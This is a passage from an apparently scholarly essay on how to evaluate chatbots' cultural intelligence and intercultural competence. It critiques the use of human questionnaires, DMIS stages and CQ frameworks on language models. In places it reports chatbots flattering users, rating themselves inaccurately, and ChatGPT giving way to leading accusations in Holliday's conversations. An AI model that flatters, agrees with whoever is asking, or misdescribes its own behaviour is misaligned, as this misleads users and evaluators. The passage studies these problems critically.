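The prompt is also ambiguous, because "I am from Japan" doesn't say where the user works or who the colleague is. If the user works in Toronto and the colleague is Canadian, Japanese honorifics are irrelevant, and an evaluator who gives marks for them is rewarding a guess. If both work in Osaka, the user is not dealing with another culture. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge this second problem as a limitation. The human models mostly describe outsiders, but many people will ask a chatbot for help with relationships inside their own culture.

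### Openness, curiosity and the DMIS stages

Nejadgholi and colleagues keep an element of a human model if it leaves traces in text. That rule doesn't clearly explain why they keep the DMIS stages but drop openness and curiosity. Bennett describes the stages as ways of experiencing difference, which makes them at least as internal as curiosity.

A speaker's stage does show in what they say. In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label the stages of simulated speakers turn by turn from cues such as us-versus-them talk, and they checked the labels against human judgments. But curiosity can be observed too, and teachers already grade it using AAC&U's *Intercultural Knowledge and Competence VALUE Rubric*, which universities use with the process model. The rubric gives one point for curiosity to a student who "states minimal interest in learning more about other cultures" and four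 to a student who asks complex questions and finds answers that reflect several cultural perspectives. A teacher could apply most of these criteria to a chatbot's side of a conversation, for example by checking whether it asked anything about the colleague.

Openness is harder to transfer. The rubric gives credit for starting interactions with people from other cultures, which a chatbot can't do if it only speaks when a user addresses it. But the rubric also gives credit for suspending judgment, which a reader can look for in a reply.

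Some of Nejadgholi and colleagues' decisions seem to depend on where an element sits in the original model. Deardorff lists an ethnorelative view as part of the internal outcome, so they drop it from that model as human-only. They keep the ethnorelative stages of the DMIS as observable, although the term means much the same in both models. They also drop empathy because Deardorff counts it as an internal outcome, but AAC&U lists it as a skill, and they keep skills.

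Nejadgholi and colleagues never say whether awareness of one's own culture carries over to AI. They include it under knowledge when they describe the process model, but when they sort that component, they mention only cultural and sociolinguistic knowledge. The omission is serious because Bennett, in *Becoming Interculturally Competent*, calls cultural self-awareness the missing piece in Minimization. People who can't see their own way of communicating as cultural take it for the normal one and judge others by it. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it treats American email style as good email style in general, and anyone reading its advice could spot it. Fang and colleagues kept this element, though their wording is awkward.

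Even the traces of the stages can be ambiguous. Nejadgholi and colleagues illustrate Denial with "people everywhere are basically the same" and Minimization with "deep down, all cultures want the same things". These statements are very similar, and on the IDI, agreeing with something like the first would count towards Minimization. Bennett illustrates Denial with naive questions such as "do they have television in Japan?", which show that the speaker has barely noticed the other culture. A single sentence may therefore show that a reply is ethnocentric without showing which ethnocentric stage it resembles.

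Nejadgholi and colleagues have a reply to the objection that they are still attributing an inner life to the model. They define a capability as behaviour that a particular interaction brings out, and say explicitly that they don't mean a trait the model has independently of that interaction. If they call an answer "Defense", they mean that it ranks one culture above another, not that the model feels threatened or has a world view.

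This is a good answer to that charge, but it works just as well for curiosity. A response would count as "curious" if it included a question about information the chatbot lacks, and nobody would have to claim that the chatbot wants to know it.

Nejadgholi and colleagues could defend the distinction better by arguing that some traces matter in themselves. An answer that ranks cultures can insult the reader whatever produced it. A question that sounds interested is worth less if there is no interest behind it, and a chatbot that kept asking users such questions about their homeland would soon be tiresome. Still, some questions matter because the answer would change the advice, as with the colleague's background. The researchers return to this behaviour under metacognition when they discuss limitations. They describe it as obtaining missing information before settling on a response, and say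 that evaluations of AI have hardly studied it. An evaluator could test for it under a plain name such as "asks before assuming" rather than "curiosity".

Bennett's work suggests a different objection, that behaviour without the right world view isn't worth much. He coined the term "fluent fool" for someone who has some of the language or manners of another culture but no feeling for how to use them appropriately. A test of behaviour can miss this if it includes only familiar situations. A chatbot might handle every standard apology to a colleague but fail badly when the colleague is also the user's mother-in-law. The evaluator can deal with much of this objection by testing unfamiliar cases, without making any claim about a world view. Handling such cases well is close to what Saha and colleagues call meta-cultural competence.

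### Keeping the name and changing the content

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, Google Research, 2026) uses the term "cultural intelligence" but starts from what a system must do with a user's request. It defines intelligence by outward behaviour, as the capacity to act effectively in response to changing contexts. A culturally intelligent system must notice that culture matters to a request (sensing), work out which culture is relevant (scoping), and answer well (fluency, which the paper divides into three parts).

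The last column of the table compares these capabilities with CQ. Dev and colleagues don't make this comparison, and their 93 references include no research on CQ.

| Capability | What the system has to do | Example | Nearest part of CQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tell whether the answer depends on culture | A typical breakfast does, the boiling point of water doesn't | Metacognitive, in part |
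| Scoping | Identify the relevant culture, or recognise that the request leaves it open | Whether it is polite to leave food on the plate | Metacognitive, in part |
| Fluency: epistemic fidelity | Know a wide range of facts and get them right | The rituals of a Christian wedding in Kerala | Cognitive |
| Fluency: representational richness | Show the variety within and between cultures | Parathas for breakfast in northern India, idli or dosa in the south | No separate part |
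| Fluency: pragmatic proficiency | Fit content, tone and register to local norms | "No worries" in a formal Japanese business email | Behavioural |

Cognitive and behavioural CQ have fairly clear matches, but the match for metacognitive CQ is looser. The engineer who doubted that silence meant agreement was doing something like sensing, but metacognitive CQ also includes monitoring one's interpretation and revising it. Although Dev and colleagues allow a system to use the earlier conversation as a clue to the relevant culture, their examples are single requests, which mostly leave out this monitoring and revising. Nejadgholi and colleagues keep both as part of competence.

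Google's framework drops motivational CQ entirely. Its evaluators may not need it, since a chatbot doesn't have to adjust to living abroad, but a high score would reflect only three of the four parts of cultural intelligence in people.

Representational richness is the most useful addition, because CQ has no separate capability that would catch the "sophisticated stereotyping" Rockstuhl and Van Dyne suspected. Sensing also includes recognising when culture is irrelevant, as with the chemical symbol for gold. Scoping covers some problems a traveller would rarely face, such as a user who has a US internet address but writes the British word "flat".

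Scoping also deals with the ambiguity in the apology prompt. The colleague may not share the user's nationality, so the system should either ask or offer alternatives. Dev and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user wants to know how to disagree with the boss in a meeting. Their ideal system asks for context, then recommends direct debate if the setting is Dutch and an indirect approach or a private conversation if it is Japanese. Asking is clearly right, but advice that depends only on nationality is somewhat limited in representational richness, since Dutch offices also differ from one another.

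If the name is kept, readers may assume the evidence comes with it. Rockstuhl and Van Dyne's meta-analysis covers scores on CQ questionnaires and provides no evidence on whether a system that is good at scoping will be helpful to its users. Dev and colleagues say that a single number often fails to capture all the capabilities, and they warn that people may take a high score as proof that a system is safe and suitable for their own setting. A name that psychologists have used for more than twenty years makes that misunderstanding more likely.

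The benchmark CQ-Bench has a wider gap between its name and what it tests. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (Liu, Dey and colleagues, 2025) cites Earley and Ang for the idea of cultural intelligence but tests only one ability, inferring people's values from what they say. GPT-4o-mini wrote stories in which four or five characters chat casually while hinting at their values, such as the belief that work is a duty towards society. In one task, the model being tested has to pick the values in a story from 15 candidates. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, both since superseded, scored about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three human participants averaged 0.77 on a small sample of the stories.

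The models' score is better described as "inferring unstated values", and it doesn't show that they had reached human-level cultural intelligence. The task doesn't require them to adapt to anyone, and Liu and colleagues designed it not to rely on explicit cultural knowledge. Their subtitle does narrow the claim to "metacognitive" cultural intelligence, but metacognition in CQ includes monitoring one's own thinking, whereas the models had to interpret other people's values.

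### Doing without a human model

Without its name, Google's framework would look much like a test written for AI from scratch. Sühr and colleagues have called for AI-specific tests. A developer writing one could start with user complaints, such as a meal plan that includes a forbidden ingredient, or an answer that assumes an American setting when the question didn't mention one. The developer wouldn't need to decide whether a chatbot can be open or curious, and nobody could mistake the result for a CQ score.

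The drawback is that the test will cover only what its designers think of. People whose communication style has never been questioned may not think to check whether a chatbot treats that style as normal. Both Bennett and Deardorff's panel point to self-awareness, and a designer who ignores their work has to work out its importance independently. User complaints may not reveal the chatbot's bias either, because users who share its assumptions have no reason to complain.

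A human model of intercultural competence can help an evaluator choose what to test, even if the evaluator doesn't adopt its definition of competence. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) uses a model by Thomas to choose four types of situation, including conflict and its resolution, and builds 15 scenarios around settings such as art exhibitions and food festivals. The model widens the range of the test, and the evaluator can still name the score after what the system did.

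For a chatbot, the best starting point is probably to keep the elements that show in behaviour, as long as the evaluator looks for the behaviour itself rather than relying on its heading in the human model. Before deciding on an element, the evaluator should try to write one answer that would show it and one that would count against it. This is easy for awareness of one's own culture and possible for the useful part of curiosity. It is much harder for enjoying the company of foreigners, and an evaluator who leaves that out should say so next to the score. The apology test would also need to check whether the draft admits the mistake, which the original definition of competence includes but the three levels don't mention.

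## Finding a counterpart for attitudes and motivation

Deardorff's process model starts with attitudes, and motivation is one of the four components of CQ. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave both out of their taxonomy, and Google's framework also omits motivation. These omissions may well be right, but an evaluator should first check whether anything in a language model could correspond to an attitude such as openness to other cultures.

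Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a school chatbot asked why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. An open-minded teacher would explain what the healing means to the people who use it, and might ask what the pupil has seen at home. A chatbot can write the same reply, but whether that makes it open to other cultures depends on what an attitude is.

### Three accounts of an attitude

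Philosophers of mind have no agreed answer, but three of their accounts are useful here.

On the representational account, an attitude is an inner state that represents something and causes behaviour. The teacher remains open while she is asleep, and could remain so for years without meeting a custom that tests her. A chatbot would be open only if some lasting pattern inside the model produced its open replies. Its answer about healing is weak evidence of such a pattern, because a model that had only learned the tone of good textbooks could give the same answer.

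On the dispositional account, an attitude is nothing more than a tendency to act, speak and feel in certain ways. The teacher is open if she hears the healer out, changes her mind when she learns something, and doesn't feel contempt. A chatbot could have at most the behavioral part of this disposition, and one good answer wouldn't establish even that. The evaluator would have to test it with many customs, wordings and users, including users who invite it to sneer.

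On the interpretive account, which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous, having an attitude depends on how well attributing it helps others predict behaviour. People call the teacher open because this helps them guess how she will treat the next unfamiliar custom. It would be reasonable to call the chatbot open if that predicted its replies better than a plainer description, such as "it agrees with whoever is asking". Both descriptions fit a polite reply to a polite pupil. They predict different replies when the pupil calls the healers frauds, since a merely agreeable chatbot would join in.

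A common objection is that a language model has no attitudes and only plays a character. Developers first train a model to continue text of every kind, including bigoted speeches, and then to reply as a helpful assistant. A user can often get the model to play a different character instead. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, wrote instructions that set a personality trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models they tested this way, questionnaire scores closely tracked the requested level (an average rank correlation of at least .80). A person could also pretend to be narrow-minded, but would normally still have their own views.

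The objection is strongest against the representational account, because a pattern inside the model might represent the openness of the character the model is playing, much as a novelist keeps in mind the opinions of a character she detests. It is weaker against the dispositional account. An assistant that stays in character in nearly every conversation is open for nearly every user's purposes, although the disposition then belongs to the model together with its instructions. On the interpretive account, the attitude can belong to the character, and predictions based on it hold as long as the model keeps playing that character.

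An evaluator can use the dispositional account without settling this dispute. It is the most practical of the three because tests can supply the evidence it requires. "Openness" would then mean a tendency of one model under one set of instructions, and the evaluator should also report how easily a user's messages can override it.

### Four possible counterparts

| Candidate | How an evaluator would measure it | How it can mislead |
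|---|---|---|
| Answers to a questionnaire | Have the model rate statements such as "I enjoy meeting people from other cultures" | The model may have learned which answers look good |
| Framing of text | Score how replies present unfamiliar customs | Stock phrases can sound respectful |
| Unprompted behaviour | Count useful questions about the user's context that the user did not request | A habit of asking looks like interest |
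| Internal activations | Find a pattern that separates open from dismissive replies, then alter it | The pattern may stand for politeness, or for somebody else's openness |

To assess framing, the evaluator collects replies about many practices, and human raters or an LLM judge score each reply, for instance on a scale based on Bennett's stages. However, a chatbot can begin every reply with a line about rich and diverse traditions and then judge each tradition by American standards. Framing is probably more revealing when the prompt isn't explicitly about culture. The evaluator could request job references for two applicants with identical records, one of whom grew up abroad, and compare how the letters describe them.

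To test unprompted behaviour, the evaluator needs requests whose best answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. Some requests should need no question, because otherwise a chatbot that ends every reply with a question would get full marks. Counting question marks would also miss good replies that offer two alternatives instead of asking.

Behaviour is also the most plausible place to look for motivation. An evaluator could check whether a chatbot makes the same effort for less familiar cultures, even though it can't have a bad week like the engineer on her first posting. For example, the evaluator could compare how many sources the chatbot consults when planning a wedding in Kerala and one in Kent. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because there may be fewer sources for Kerala.

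Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. An evaluator could record them for pairs of open and dismissive replies on the same topics, look for a pattern that separates the two, and check whether it also separates them on new topics. A more convincing test would be to strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the replies change. Researchers have an advantage here over psychologists, who can't directly change a student's openness and repeat the interview.

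A successful experiment of this kind would not solve the novelist problem. A model needs some representation of openness to describe an open-minded character, so finding one does not show whether the openness is the model's own. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires such interventions only from researchers who claim that a model works by a human-like process. An evaluator who only wants to describe how a chatbot treats other cultures does not need them.

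### Giving models human questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest of the four to try. The Utrecht University thesis *Artificial Culture* ran three experiments on ChatGPT. Two used a questionnaire to assess and reassess its cultural intelligence. The third gave it critical incidents, which are short accounts of encounters between cultures that went wrong or became awkward. The thesis concludes that ChatGPT's cultural intelligence is "rather pronounced", especially on certain subdimensions.

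Combining the questionnaire with critical incidents is a good idea, because the incidents require ChatGPT to apply its supposed intelligence. The questionnaire alone would show much less. Developers train chatbots to be friendly and helpful, and such a character would naturally agree that it enjoys other cultures. Repeating the questionnaire can show that this answer is stable, but not that it is true.

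*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger self-rating study of more recent models. It had 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, then compared the results with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closed models described themselves coherently, and their closest matches included Data from *Star Trek*, Vision from *WandaVision* and Janet from *The Good Place*. All three are well-meaning artificial beings, so the closed models described themselves roughly as television would lead one to expect. The open-source models gave noisier and more contradictory answers.

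Prama and colleagues find that the models' self-ratings don't match their known failures. Models that rate themselves as precise also make things up, and models that rate themselves as kind also flatter their users. The instructions asked each model to rate how it typically behaves in conversation, but a model has no memory of its other conversations. The researchers conclude that the same training shapes both the ratings and the models' behaviour, and that the ratings should not count as neutral measurements of that behaviour.

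A human trait can easily change meaning when it is applied to a machine. In the study, two annotators searched developers' documents for the traits that each company claims for its models. They recorded OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as "open" rather than "guarded", and their evidence included the phrases "open-source family" and "permissive licensing". These phrases describe a kind of openness, but it concerns the software's licence rather than the model's character.

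For a direct comparison of questionnaire scores with behaviour, the best evidence is Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Each questionnaire had a realistic task to go with it:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
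- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to large American cities. The researchers checked whether white users got better-off areas.
- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to someone in authority.

The answers were only moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt also left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B only 19% on the sexism one, about what random choice among five or six options would give. Both are small models, but most of the larger ones also fell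 well short of full consistency.

Scores on the different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (.47). Respect for authority was associated with more "benevolent" sexism, which idealises women as pure and in need of protection (.43), and concern for fairness with less hostile sexism (−.37). All three correlations are in the expected direction, though imprecise because they come from only 17 models. They are not enough on their own to show that the questionnaires work.

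However, the questionnaires had low ecological validity, because their scores did not agree with behaviour in realistic tasks. For sexism and racism, the correlations between score and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave worse. For morality, the correlations were either negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote about a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit". Larger models in the same family tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire but favour white users more on the housing task.

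Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's trained caution, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. They used only one task for each questionnaire, and another task might have given a different result. They didn't test openness to other cultures, but "I enjoy meeting people from other cultures" has an equally obvious good answer, so I expect the same problem.

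### Whether the statements mean the same thing

Psychologists have another way to check a questionnaire, which doesn't require any observed behaviour. They test for measurement invariance, in this case between people and models. The usual starting point is a simple equation for the answer to one statement:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *X* is the rating someone gives, and *ξ* (xi) is their true level of the construct, such as openness, where 0 is the average. The intercept *α* is the rating that someone of average openness would give. The loading *λ* is how much the rating rises when openness rises by one unit. The error *ε* is everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word.

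Suppose a person and a chatbot both rate the statement "I enjoy meeting people from other cultures" 6 out of 7. If the intercept for people is 4 and the loading is 1, then, ignoring error, the person's openness is 2, well above average. If the intercept for chatbots is 6 and the loading is 0, because they have all learned to sound enthusiastic, then we can't infer the chatbot's openness, if it has any, from its rating.

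Full invariance means that respondents with the same level of the construct have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of group. A weaker version, which requires only equal loadings, isn't enough for comparing averages, as the CQS results from Romania, Turkey and Iceland showed. Lin therefore wants researchers to show that intercepts, or the equivalent thresholds for rating scales, also match before they compare people's scores with a model's. Evaluators can skip this check when they describe a single model but may need it when they rank several.

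*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) looked for such differences in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using questionnaires for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include openness to experience. These questionnaires contain reversed statements, so someone who agrees that they are outgoing should disagree that they are reserved. The models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, their bias towards agreeing was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, while the average among about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people.

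The researchers then had each model answer a 60-statement questionnaire as 100 different characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga every day. In people, the answers fall into five groups, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced this pattern clearly. The table shows results from the version in which each character answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

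| Respondents | Internal consistency (usually acceptable from .70) | Fit of the five-trait model (usually acceptable from .95) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .71 |

Internal consistency measures how strongly answers to statements about the same trait correlate. Llama 2 scores higher than people on it but fits the five-trait model worst of all, so a high score doesn't show that the questionnaire measures the intended trait. The five-trait model's fit to the human data also falls short of the usual standard, and those data come from a different Big Five questionnaire, so the gap between GPT-4 and people is only approximate.

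A later paper by the same group, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), provides data on a single statement about being inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. The statement's loading was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human loading describes differences between people and the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of one model. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not produce a loading of .60 either. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

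Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died. They also warn against being reassured by human-looking averages. A model that gives the same answer to every statement will score near the middle of the scale once the reversed statements are scored, and human averages are near the middle too.

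Their alternative is to find out how AI systems differ in behaviour, define traits from those differences, and then build tests for them. Some human traits, such as anxiety, might turn out to be meaningless for models, while some useful traits of models might have no human equivalent. For openness, an evaluator would first look at how chatbots differ in responding to an unfamiliar custom, then name the trait. Researchers still have much to settle, including what would count as a representative sample of models and whether one model resembles a person or a population.

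### The case for personality scores

Serapio-García and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. They tested 18 models, up to GPT-4o in later versions of the paper, with two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests. To get varied answers, they simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats.

In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. In models without extra training to follow instructions, the correlations were close to zero. Openness scores also correlated with creativity scores, as they do in people, at .59 to .84. However, the creativity tests were themselves self-reports, so these correlations show that the models' answers were consistent with each other, but not that models with high openness scores produced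 creative work.

These results are compatible with the poor fit that Sühr and colleagues found in 2023. Two questionnaires can agree closely even when the answers to neither fall into the right five groups. The studies also used different models and questionnaires, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that PaLM may be better at simulating human personalities. Jung and colleagues also object that the results may depend on which biographies the researchers chose.

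The studies seem to disagree more seriously about behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues found that instructing a model to adopt a personality also changed how it wrote social media posts. But the instruction affected both the questionnaire score and the posts, so we would expect the two to move together. Jung's team compared models without assigning them a character, which is closer to what a buyer choosing between chatbots needs to know. Together, the findings suggest that a questionnaire can show whether a model has taken on a requested character but is a poor guide to how it treats people by default.

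To improve the statements, Lin recommends removing wording that only makes sense for humans, tying each item to something observable, and choosing a cautious name for the result. For example, "I enjoy meeting people from other cultures" could become "the reply explains an unfamiliar custom before judging it". An outside rater would score this item, so it would no longer be a self-report.

Big Five openness also differs from the openness in Deardorff's model. The Big Five trait covers imagination and artistic interests, and someone can love experimental theatre but despise their neighbours' religion. Even a valid score would be only indirect evidence of attitudes toward other cultures.

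### Measuring curiosity through questions

In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) try to measure an attitude, curiosity, through what models do. They collected questions on 16 topics that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then generated questions on the same topics as if someone from each country had written them.

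The models' questions varied less from country to country than people's did, and their style was closest to that of people in Western countries. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, was closest to the human style overall, and GPT-5 was furthest from it. The models were worse at guessing which topics interest people. Across countries, Llama 3 8B's topic rankings had a correlation of only .17 with the human ones, and the other five models had negative correlations.

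This part of the study measures imitation more than curiosity. A model that perfectly reproduced the questions of an incurious population would get a perfect score. The human questions came from anonymous users of one website, and many of the questions were translated into English with Google Translate. The results show that a model playing a Brazilian may be a poor guide to what Brazilians want to know, but they don't show whether the model would take an interest in a Brazilian user.

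A smaller experiment comes closer to that. The researchers gave several versions of Llama 3 8B a set of 70 statements that invite a follow-up question, such as one about a guest who walked straight into someone's kitchen. The instructions called the model a curious agent but didn't tell it to ask anything. The original model never asked a question. A version with all its weights retrained on people's questions asked a question in 20% of cases. When the researchers instead trained only a small set of added weights, the model asked one in 75% of cases. Nearly all the questions were relevant.

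Some replies expressed interest without asking a question. In response to a statement about Brazilian football, for example, the original model called itself "intrigued by the vibrant cultural practices." When the fully retrained version asked no question, it often wrote that it was interested in something and then carried on with statements. A questionnaire, or a judge looking for warm language, might have counted such replies as curious. The researchers had trained the retrained version to ask questions and then told it to be curious, so the 75% shows that developers can teach the habit but is little evidence of what newer chatbots do by default.

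Borah and colleagues also report that curiosity improves scores on three cultural benchmarks. With the best retrained model, generating questions first raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.1% on one, from 64.7% to 68.2% on another, and from 48.5% to 56.2% on the third. But the models answered their own questions, with no user involved, and were compared with a model that had to respond immediately. Some of the gain, perhaps all of it, may come from the extra reasoning before answering.

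An evaluator could adapt the experiment by dropping the instruction to be curious and using requests whose right answer depends on information the user has left out. A simulated user would supply that information when asked, and the score would depend on whether the final advice improved. This would be a good test of whether the chatbot asks for information it needs, though it wouldn't show that the chatbot wanted to know.

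### Leaving attitudes out

Nejadgholi and colleagues leave attitudes out partly because earlier research suggests that language models have no stable moral or normative stance. Instructions easily change a model's personality scores, and questionnaires failed to predict behaviour, at least for the constructs Jung's team tested. Both findings support leaving attitudes out. Saying that a model "respects" other cultures implies that it has a constant attitude, but the next instruction may change it.

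An evaluator also loses little in practice by leaving the element out, because a test of sensitivity can cover the framing of replies and a test of adaptation can cover questions about the user's context.

Leaving out attitudes and motivation limits what an evaluator can claim. The definition that Deardorff's panel preferred includes attitudes, so an evaluator who doesn't test them can't certify intercultural competence in that sense. An evaluator who doesn't test motivation can't certify cultural intelligence as the CQ model defines it. The evaluator also can't explain why a chatbot was polite about spiritual healing.

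The most serious loss is the ability to predict behaviour outside the test. If a teacher is open to other cultures, her colleagues can reasonably expect her to be fair about customs she has never met. A chatbot's good answers about healing and funerals don't justify the same expectation about arranged marriage, or about healing after another company has rewritten its instructions. Its developer could still report that, under the default instructions, it asked for missing context in, say, 70% of the requests that needed it, and stayed respectful when users mocked a custom. But calling it open-minded would imply that it also behaves well towards customs nobody had tested.

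## Using stages of intercultural sensitivity as a scale

Bennett's six stages look convenient for evaluation because they are already ordered from least to most sensitive. An evaluator could score each reply from 0 (Denial) to 5 (Integration), and a developer could report the average.

The DMIS describes how people come to see their own culture as one of several, so the stage of a remark depends partly on who makes it. If a Japanese manager said that Japanese offices are more considerate than American ones, it would be Defense, because she is ranking her own culture above another. From an American who has come back from Tokyo disgusted with his compatriots, the same remark would be reversal. If a chatbot writes the same sentence, an evaluator can see that it ranks two cultures, but can't choose between these labels without deciding which culture, if any, is the chatbot's own.

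### Whether a model has a home culture

Chatbots usually deny having a culture. When Jones (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude about theirs in *Culture Machines*, both answered that they were AI systems without a culture or identity. Jones, an applied linguist, argues that these answers come from a recognisable culture. They are in a standard English associated with certain kinds of people, reflect an assumption that communication should be clear, and promote values such as honesty and harmlessness. Both chatbots also name the company that made them, which Jones compares to introducing oneself by tribe or clan. Users who speak differently or have other values may notice this culture immediately, while users who share it do not notice it.

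A person who talked this way would probably be at Minimization. But the same denial is weaker evidence from a chatbot, which may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say about itself. The advice it gives, such as how to write an email, is better evidence.

Jones admits that he is being provocative, and suggests that AI has culture in the way that books, films and institutions do. That seems right, and it limits what the DMIS can describe. A Victorian novel has a culture of origin, but it can't progress from Defense to Minimization because it has no experiences that could change its perspective on other cultures.

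Another approach is to ask chatbots about values. In *From Bytes to Biases*, Messner, Greene and Matalone (2023) gave ChatGPT and Bard, Google's forerunner to Gemini, 39 questions from GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership. They compared the answers with national scores on nine dimensions. ChatGPT came closest to Finland, French-speaking Switzerland, English-speaking Canada, China and Australia. Bard's five nearest matches included Australia, the United States and Israel.

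The list of nearest countries is weak evidence that the chatbots reflect one culture, because some country will be nearest whatever they answer, and the list includes both Finland and China. The pattern across countries is more convincing, with both chatbots closest to English-speaking and economically competitive ones. This fits Jones's observations, but it comes from self-reports by two systems from 2023.

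We may learn more from how a chatbot describes other people. Holliday (2026), in *ChatGPT as naïve but knowledgeably responsive research assistant*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to describe an Iranian woman who sees a doctor in Britain about a cough. In the description, the doctor's direct questions make her uneasy, because in Iran "she might have been offered tea and gentle small talk" first. Holliday, who studies intercultural communication, had once seen a doctor in Iran about a cough and found him no less direct than British doctors.

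Holliday then asked for the doctor's report on the same patient, and asked ChatGPT whether the report was Orientalist, meaning shaped by Western fantasies about the East. ChatGPT agreed that it was and suggested other reasons for the woman's hesitation, such as anxiety or unfamiliarity with British health care. When Holliday pressed further, ChatGPT also gave up the idea that British and "Eastern" values are fundamentally different.

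In *Working with ChatGPT* (2026), Holliday found the same pattern when he asked for a scene at a British university. ChatGPT wrote about three students in a café. James from Manchester jokes about the assignment and likes to work close to the deadline, while Mei from China sits upright, smiles politely and wants an outline. Holliday then asked how the linguist Suresh Canagarajah would see the scene. ChatGPT drew on Canagarajah's work in its next version, where the students adapted to one another and national habits no longer explained their behaviour.

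If a person had given these answers, a trainer would struggle to place them on the DMIS. The first answers sort people by nationality, while the later ones, only a question or two afterward, sound like Acceptance or beyond. ChatGPT may be able to give a more critical view but not do so until someone asks for it, or it may just be agreeing with the person asking. Holliday suspects that its criticism could be mirroring his own questions, and "don't you think that this report is Orientalist" is a very leading question.

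An evaluator could test this by making the same accusation against a description that contains no stereotypes. If the chatbot admits to stereotyping there too, it is only agreeing with the user. Holliday's few conversations show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or whether newer paid models share it. In any case, the evaluator should score the chatbot's first answer separately from its answer after a challenge, because most users won't know enough to challenge the first one.

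These examples fit a more modest view, that a model has only default assumptions, which prompts can change. Jones points out that users can ask a chatbot to speak as a member of any culture they like, although they may get a stereotype instead. When he asked ChatGPT to describe New York's birds in the voice of an African American birdwatcher, it began with "Yo, check it out!" and compared the peregrine falcon to Jay-Z. Jones thought the reply sounded like a white man doing an impression.

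"Default" is a better description than "home culture" because it doesn't imply a childhood or a sense of belonging, and a default can change with the language of the prompt, the developer's instructions or the model version. An evaluator can also measure it by requesting a wedding plan, a condolence letter and a school lunch menu in several languages, without naming a country, and recording whose customs appear. A separate score could cover whether the chatbot mentions that it has assumed those customs.

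Ease in two cultures doesn't guarantee sensitivity to a third, as with Bennett's expatriate children. Likewise, a chatbot's fluent answers about the United States and Japan would not show how it treats Mongolia. So even if learning from texts from all over the world gives models many home cultures, they don't necessarily start out ethnorelative.

### Reading a stage from text

An evaluator can label only the text and leave the question of a home culture open. Nejadgholi and colleagues propose this, treating the stages as ways of framing difference. Readers must then be able to tell the stages apart, and there is some evidence that they can. Bennett cites the original IDI research, in which raters with minimal training were highly consistent in sorting interview statements into stages. But the people in those interviews were describing their own experience of cultural difference, and a chatbot's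 reply about funeral etiquette gives a rater less evidence to judge from.

Nejadgholi and colleagues propose nearly identical phrases for Denial and Minimization, which suggests that these two stages are especially hard to separate. A claim that people are alike may also be true. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether her Somali patients feel pain after an operation as her Norwegian patients do. "Yes, people everywhere feel pain" is the right answer, not Minimization, and a paragraph about cultural differences could lead her to undertreat someone. If she asks instead why one patient never tells her that he is in pain, the same answer would be Minimization, because it would ignore differences in how people show pain and to whom.

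Bennett's example has the same ambiguity. A person moves from Defense to Minimization when they stop seeing immigrants as "coming to take our jobs" and start seeing them as "trying to save their children". The new description may be accurate, but Bennett places it in Minimization because the speaker has made the immigrants less threatening by fitting them into a familiar category, parents.

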